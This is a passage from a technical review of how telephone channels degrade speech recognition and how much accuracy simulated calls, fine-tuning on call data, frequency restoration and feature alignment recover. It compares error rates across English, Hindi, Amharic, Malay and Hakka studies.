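The results for the smaller MMS model weaken that objection. The team did fine-tune the 300-million-parameter version, and it was still 11.9 points behind Krutrim's encoder in English and 12.5 in Hindi. Adapters can also work well on calls. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, Abdelkhalik (2026) kept the weights of a general speech encoder fixed and added 3.1 million adapter parameters. The resulting system got 19.20% of words wrong on a Saudi customer-service call, against 19.27% for a specialised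 Arabic model with 2 billion parameters. But the test was a single call with one speaker, and the system also had a newly trained 41.5-million-parameter component that turned the encoder's output into text.

A more serious problem is that MMS 300M did worse than the Conformer, which had no pre-training. General pre-training did better than none on Vieting and colleagues' medical calls, and *Comparing CTC and LFMMI for out-of-domain adaptation of wav2vec 2.0 acoustic model* (2021) also reports significant gains from it on conversational speech. Godambe and colleagues describe in detail how they trained their own model, but for MMS they refer only to official recipes. Poorly chosen settings could explain part of the MMS model's deficit.

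The English error rate for the 1B MMS model is also inconsistent, at 26.0% in the text and 28.9% in the table. The 26.0% figure can't be a weighted average of the rates for agents (26.6%) and customers (32.4%), because it is lower than both. At 28.9%, the 1B model is worse than the 300M model in English, although the text describes it as slightly better. The overall MMS scores also seem to give customers less weight than the other rows do. With the usual weight, the 1B model's Hindi rate would be about 30.0% instead of 29.4%. The gap to Krutrim's encoder remains large with either correction.

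That gap still can't be attributed to bandwidth, because the 100,000 hours match the test in topic, speaking style, accents and probably recording equipment, as well as in sampling rate. Godambe and colleagues kept the test agents out of the transcribed training data but don't report excluding them from the untranscribed calls, so the encoder may have been trained on some of their voices. NeMo's English model, which was not trained on any of those 100,000 hours, matched the encoder after fine-tuning on the same 50 hours. NeMo's Hindi model trailed by 4.3 points. Godambe and colleagues suggest that this is because the English model was trained on 24,500 hours of transcribed speech and the Hindi one on only 2,900.

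The pre-training methods differ too. *CCC-wav2vec 2.0* (Lodagala, Ghosh and Umesh, 2022) changed only the method and cut the error rate on Switchboard by up to 14.9% in relative terms. *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026) got better recognition by pre-training on the longest half of a collection than on all of it, so the length of the clips can also matter. These effects could explain some of the difference between MMS and Krutrim's encoder, but they seem too small to explain all of it.

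The other experiments give a rough idea of how large an advantage to expect. The next table compares fully fine-tuned models pre-trained on general data with models pre-trained on a large amount of telephone speech, either alone or in addition to general data.

| Calls tested | Transcribed calls for fine-tuning | General pre-training | Telephone pre-training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
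| American English | 10 hours | 15.6% | 10.8% | 31% |
| Indian English (Krutrim) | 50 hours | 27.3% | 15.4% | 44% |
| Hindi (Krutrim) | 50 hours | 31.5% | 19.0% | 40% |
| German, medical | 177 hours | 17.9% | 17.8% | 1% |
| Vietnamese, medical | 219 hours | 29.4% | 27.4% | 7% |

With 50 hours of transcripts, Krutrim's encoder has a larger advantage than Hsu and colleagues found with ten, even though more transcribed telephone speech should shrink the advantage by letting fine-tuning make up for more of what pre-training lacked. The weak MMS setup, the close match in topic and speakers, and the large amount of audio are all plausible reasons. To separate them, Krutrim could pre-train the same Conformer on 100,000 hours of wideband Indian speech, on a narrowband copy of those recordings, and on calls to an unrelated company.

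## How much of the lost accuracy can be recovered?

Fine-tuning on ten hours of telephone speech cut one English recogniser's word error rate on calls from 20.9% to 13.2%. An Amharic recogniser still got 60.7% of words wrong on a simulated 2G line, even after training on more than a thousand hours of speech and on simulated calls.

How much accuracy training recovers also helps separate the two causes described earlier, an unfamiliar signal and lost information. Errors that disappear after training suggest that the signal was unfamiliar. Errors that remain are weaker evidence of lost information, because the training may have been too short or its audio too unlike the test audio.

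### Making simulated calls for training

Few companies have many transcribed calls, and privacy rules often prevent them from sharing the ones they have. Simulation turns clean, transcribed speech into something close to a call, and the transcript stays valid because the words don't change. *Where Words Begin and End* uses five steps:

1. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz.
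2. Software resamples the recording to 8 kHz.
3. A real codec program encodes and decodes it, using G.711, G.726, GSM, Opus or MP3. A sixth version skips the codec.
4. Software measures how much the codec delayed the sound and shifts the recording back.
5. Software resamples the result to 16 kHz, the rate the model expects.

By default, half of the training clips go through one of these six conditions, chosen at random, and half of those also get white noise. The fourth step corrects the reference times for when each word begins and ends, which the model also learns. MP3 at 8 kHz delays the sound by 138 milliseconds, so every reference time would be wrong without this correction. A model that only transcribes would not need it.

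Abdelkhalik used a shorter procedure on Saudi television speech, downsampling it to 8 kHz, coding it with µ-law G.711 and upsampling it again. A recogniser trained on this speech and on real Saudi calls was about as accurate as the much larger Cohere Transcribe on clean Emirati speech, and significantly more accurate when the Emirati speech was put through the same telephone simulation. Its advantage may be smaller on telephone lines unlike those in its training data.

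For Thai, Boonpramuk and colleagues made 52 hours of training audio by collecting prompted speech through a messaging app, converting it to µ-law and then adding background noise. Adding the noise last differs from a real call, where noise enters at the microphone and the codec processes it together with the voice. The team also had staff call the company's voicebot over the live telephone network, which supplied real channel effects without using customers' calls.

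Simulations can differ from real lines in other ways that affect accuracy. The simulated calls in *Where Words Begin and End* contain little below about 250 Hz, while 116 recordings of one side of a real call typically reached down to 94 Hz. Zolkepli tested software that isolates a caller's voice and found that real telephone audio had a faint, even noise above the speech band, which the simulated training calls lacked. On noisy calls, this faint noise did no harm by itself, but combined with the narrow band it did more harm than the narrow band alone. After further training for the telephone line, recognisers got 466 words right instead of 428 on quiet calls, but did no better on noisy ones.

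### How much simulated calls improve word timing

*Where Words Begin and End* tests how much of the lost accuracy training can recover in word timing, rather than transcription. A version of Whisper receives the correct transcript and has to find when each word starts and ends. The table gives the average distance, in milliseconds, between the model's word boundaries and those that people marked.

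| Training clips degraded | Clean speech, six test sets | Six simulated conditions | AMR-NB and G.723.1, not in training | Real landline calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 24.5 |
| A quarter | 12.4 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Half | 12.5 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 23.2 |
| Three quarters | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 23.0 |
| All | 13.0 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 23.0 |

The two columns for simulated calls use read sentences from TIMIT. On the clean versions of those sentences, the model trained without simulated calls had an average error of 10.4 milliseconds. The six conditions therefore added 6.7 milliseconds, and training on simulated calls removed 5.9 of them, or 88%. The narrow band alone added 6.1 milliseconds. For this task, most of the error added by a narrow band arose because the model hadn't been trained on such audio.

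Accuracy lost to AMR-NB was harder to recover. Including AMR-NB in the training made little difference. The timing error averaged 12.6 milliseconds over two runs with the codec, while individual runs without it ranged from 12.7 to 13.2. This suggests that AMR-NB permanently removes some timing detail.

Simulated calls helped much less on real landlines, where they reduced the error by only 1.3 milliseconds. The model had already trained on 2.1 hours of real telephone conversations. Two changes unrelated to sound helped more. Letting the model read each word before placing it in time lowered the error on real calls from 23.2 to 18.4 milliseconds, and putting deliberate mistakes in the training transcripts lowered it to 16.4. Much of the difficulty therefore came from following unpredictable conversation, which a telephone filter cannot simulate.

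Simulated tests can be misleading because a gain on simulated audio may not carry over to real calls. One model was trained with a more elaborate simulation that imitates call-centre audio. On TIMIT sentences degraded in the same way, its error was 13.4 milliseconds, compared with about 16.4 for a similar model trained on the six simpler conditions. On real landline calls, training with the more elaborate simulation made no measurable difference.

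### More data and simulated calls in Amharic

Marilign and colleagues tested whether training on simulated calls improves transcription. They took Ethio-ASR-Amharic, the model with the lowest average error rate on their benchmark, and trained it further on a collection of 1,115 hours of Amharic, about 400 of which had automatic transcripts. They compared the effect of the larger collection with the effect of putting 10% or 40% of the clips through telephone simulations.

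The larger collection with 10% of the clips degraded gave the lowest error rates on degraded speech. In the 2G condition, the error rate fell from 79.4% to 60.7%. More data alone consistently helped more than simulated calls alone. On the WAXAL recordings, which the team calls read speech, the error rate rose from 23.2% to 25.8%.

The simulated 2G line added 38.8 points to the original model's error rate on the studio dialogues. The new training removed 18.7 of those points, or 48%, but some of the improvement may be unrelated to the line. If the extra data also lowered the error rate on the clean dialogues from 40.6% to, for example, 30%, the line would still add about 31 points. The team shows the new model's score on clean dialogues only in a chart.

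The larger collection includes 103 hours of the Shewa dialect, which is one reason to expect a general improvement. The eight test speakers speak the Addis Ababa and Shewa varieties, so part of the benefit of more data may come from a closer match in dialect. The training data and the test also use the same simulations, so a model may do less well on an equally poor line with different distortions.

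### Training on mixed bandwidths

Researchers trained recognisers on several kinds of audio at once before the current large models existed. In *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) combined 162,000 hours of English from Google services, including 117,000 hours from YouTube and about 1,000 from call centres. During training, they gave each clip a one-half probability of being downsampled to 8 kHz and then upsampled to 16 kHz. The table compares the word error rates of models trained on part of the data with those of models trained on all of it.

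| Test set | Voice search and dictation | Call centres only | YouTube only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, 16 kHz | 7.7% | 97.8% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| The same dictation, 8 kHz | 8.2% | 24.1% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Call centre | 25.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Telephone conversations | 31.4% | 27.8% | 24.2% | 20.9% |

Google's model trained only on call-centre audio had a 97.8% error rate on wideband dictation. Downsampling the same recordings to 8 kHz reduced it to 24.1%. Hsu and colleagues later saw a similar failure in a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on calls, but they did not test it on downsampled recordings. Given the Google result, both models probably failed because their training audio lacked frequencies above 4 kHz.

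Removing everything above 4,000 Hz added only 0.3 points to the error rate of the model trained on all the data, so the missing band carried little useful information for English dictation. The loss may be larger for surnames over a mobile line, because the test included no telephone codec and a large language model trained on search queries and dictation helped to resolve unclear words. The same speech model got 20.9% of words wrong in telephone conversations, which suggests that most of those errors had causes other than bandwidth.

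None of the models in the table had been trained on the telephone conversations. Narayanan and colleagues then took the model trained on all the data and fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of these conversations.

| Telephone speech for fine-tuning | WER on telephone conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% |
| 10 hours | 13.2% |
| 30 hours | 12.2% |
| 100 hours | 11.3% |
| 700 hours | 10.1% |

Fine-tuning on the first ten hours of telephone speech brought 71% of the total improvement. A model trained from scratch on 700 hours of the same speech had an error rate of 13.5%, slightly worse than the general model fine-tuned on ten hours. Fine-tuning raised error rates on other kinds of speech by unreported amounts. Adding the telephone speech to the full training set avoided most of that increase.

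More simulation did not always help. For a model trained on all the data, adding simulated MP3 and AAC compression raised the error rate on telephone conversations from 20.9% to 22.8%, and adding simulated noise raised it to 22.3%. MP3 and AAC are designed for music and general audio, so simulating telephone codecs such as GSM or AMR could still help.

Since then, broad pre-training has largely replaced collections like Google's as the starting point. Pre-training on real calls can help further, as experiments by Hsu and colleagues and by Krutrim showed, but it requires thousands of hours of recorded calls. Newer experiments mostly take a general model and train it further on a small amount of telephone speech.

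### Training on Malay calls and testing on other speech

In November 2026, Zolkepli tested whether this small addition makes a model worse at everything else. He fine-tuned 24 models on 60 hours of transcribed calls, mostly in Malay and English, from one Malaysian call-centre company. He then evaluated them on a public benchmark of 820 clips covering 12 kinds of speech, from telephone calls to singing. The table gives character error rates, with the telephone category listed separately.

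| Model | All 12 kinds, untouched | All 12 kinds, after training | Telephone, untouched | Telephone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.9% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| Omnilingual ASR, CTC, 7B | 26.7% | 8.3% | 48.5% | 15.5% |
| Omnilingual ASR, CTC, 1B | 21.5% | 12.5% | 36.5% | 19.9% |
| MMS 1B | 15.3% | 12.2% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.6% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 11.5% |

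Further training on phone calls alone improved most models across the whole benchmark. Google's model, trained from scratch on only call-centre audio, had failed on wideband speech, but these models had already learned from large amounts of other audio and kept most of what they had learned. Whisper large-v3 lost only a little accuracy on singing, news and read sentences.

These improvements may not come from adapting to the telephone channel, because the models also learned Malay, the local mix of Malay and English, and the company's transcription style from the calls. Learning that style may explain why Qwen3-ASR 1.7B got worse on the benchmark's calls, which came from elsewhere. The benchmark has only 66 clips of calls, so small differences on them mean little.

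The measured benefit of training also depends on the baseline. When told that every clip was in Malay, the unmodified Whisper large-v3 often translated English speech, which raised its error rate from 8.9% to 14.9%. Using the higher figure as the baseline would have tripled the apparent benefit of training, from 2.9 to 8.9 percentage points.

Most of the general benefit came from very little data. Whisper small's error rate was 17.3% before fine-tuning, 11.0% after two hours of calls and 11.7% after all 60. Its accuracy on held-out recordings from the same company kept improving with more data. A company that only wants to transcribe its own calls therefore has reason to collect more, while a developer who wants a general Malay recogniser gains almost nothing after the first two hours.

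Training for too long can also do harm that a test on the company's own calls won't show. Between the second and tenth pass over the data, Whisper tiny's error rate fell from 39.7% to 30.9% on the company's calls but rose from 28.4% to 36.6% on the benchmark.

### Spontaneous and read speech in African languages

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other speech even when no telephone audio is involved. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of people spontaneously describing pictures in 19 African languages. Among models that covered all the languages, the 7B Omnilingual ASR performed best without fine-tuning, with an average word error rate of 52.3%. A much smaller version, fine-tuned separately for each language, reached 31.5%.

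The team then tested the smaller version on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud, in six of the languages. Its average error rate was 36.7% before fine-tuning and 42.0% after. The error rate rose in five languages and fell slightly in Amharic. FLEURS may have been part of the original training data, so the score before fine-tuning could be unusually favourable.

The Amharic telephone experiment used the same WAXAL collection as Olufemi and colleagues, who describe it as spontaneous speech, although Marilign and colleagues call it read speech. If WAXAL is spontaneous, the rise from 23.2% to 25.8% was a loss on the recordings the original model was best adapted to, rather than on read speech. The added dialects and automatic transcripts could then have caused it as easily as the simulated calls.

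### Restoring the missing frequencies

A program can try to rebuild the sound above 4,000 Hz instead of changing the recogniser. Basu and colleagues tested two neural networks that do this, VoiceFixer and AudioSR, on read Hindi that they had downsampled to 4 or 8 kHz. Both led to more recognition errors than ordinary resampling, which adds no new frequencies. The researchers say the restored audio sounds better but report no listening test.

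Restoration programs can mislead a recogniser, and one explanation is that they are built to make speech sound natural to listeners. A hiss in the right place sounds natural even if it belongs to the wrong consonant. If the line has made "s" and "f" hard to tell apart, ordinary resampling leaves the sound ambiguous, and the recogniser can use the rest of the sentence to decide. A restoration program may instead fill in a strong "s" where the caller said "f", which gives the recogniser clear evidence for the wrong sound.

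Information theory sets a limit on what any such program can do. Let W be the caller's words, X the telephone recording and R(X) the restored version. If R uses only the recording, then

$$I(W;R(X))\le I(W;X),$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The restored recording therefore cannot reveal more about the words than the telephone recording did. It may still help a recogniser that handles wideband audio better, because it can make an unfamiliar signal look familiar. But the two Hindi recognisers already coped well with narrowband speech, so at 8 kHz restoration had little to recover and could easily introduce errors. Training the recognisers on restored audio might have reduced the harm, but Basu and colleagues did not try it.

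Programs that fill gaps left by lost packets have a similar record, as the 2024 challenge showed.

### Aligning features with a clean recording

Huang and colleagues corrected the recogniser's internal features instead of the sound. They used the simultaneous Hakka recordings from their microphone tests, with the condenser microphone as the clean reference. They made two copies of the encoder from Whisper small and added adapters to one of them. The unchanged copy, T, processed the condenser recording, while the adapted copy, A, processed the same speech from one of seven devices. Training adjusted only the adapters, to minimise the squared difference between the outputs:

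$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert A(x_{\text{device}})-T(x_{\text{condenser}})\rVert^2.$$

This step requires simultaneous recordings but no transcripts. The team had about 180 hours per device and left the webcam out of training to test the method on an unfamiliar device. The table shows character error rates for a decoder trained on the other seven devices.

| Recording | Original encoder | Aligned encoder | Aligned encoder, retrained decoder |
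|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser microphone | 1.04% | 1.03% | 0.90% |
| Webcam | 2.48% | 2.17% | 1.70% |
| Average of all eight | 1.36% | 1.24% | 1.04% |

Alignment alone reduced the average error rate by 9%, and retraining the decoder brought the reduction to nearly 24%. The retrained version also made 13.5% fewer errors on the condenser recordings, which had no channel difference to correct, so part of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps a better fit to Hakka. Errors on the webcam recordings fell from 2.4 to 1.9 times the number on the condenser recordings, so most of the webcam's disadvantage remained.

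On Taiwanese, a different language recorded on partly different devices, alignment reduced errors by only 1% to 2%. In the one case where the team also retrained the decoder, errors fell by 5%. The team did not test telephone audio, but simulated calls would make that easy because each one comes with its clean original recording.

### Gains, data and costs compared

| Method | Test | Error before and after | Relative reduction | Data used | Effect on other speech |
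|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated calls | Word timing, simulated lines | 17.1 to 11.2 ms | 35% | Existing recordings | None unless every clip is degraded |
| More data and simulated calls | Amharic, simulated 2G | 79.4% to 60.7% WER | 24% | 1,115 hours | WAXAL rises from 23.2% to 25.8% |
| Fine-tuning on telephone speech | English telephone conversations | 20.9% to 13.2% WER | 37% | 10 hours | Worse, amount not given |
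| Fine-tuning on calls (Whisper large-v3) | Malay, telephone category | 17.8% to 11.7% CER | 34% | 60 hours | Better overall, slightly worse on some kinds |
| Feature alignment with a retrained decoder | Hakka, eight microphones | 1.36% to 1.04% CER | 24% | About 1,280 hours of simultaneous recordings | Slightly better on the clean microphone |
| Frequency restoration | Hindi, downsampled | Higher WER than ordinary resampling | None | No new speech | Not tested |

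The similar relative reductions don't show that the methods work equally well, because the tests use different languages, models and units of error, and their starting error rates range from 1.36% to 79.4%. Only the English and Malay rows use real telephone speech. The gains on simulated lines may be larger than the methods would achieve on real ones, since the word-timing model improved by 35% on simulated lines but only 5% on real ones.

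Simulated calls need no new recordings, and degrading a quarter of the clips was enough in the timing experiment. Ten hours of transcribed telephone speech is a modest amount for a company that already records its calls. Because the Malay models improved on general speech after only two hours of data, such a company could start with a small sample and check accuracy on both calls and clean speech before paying for more transcripts.
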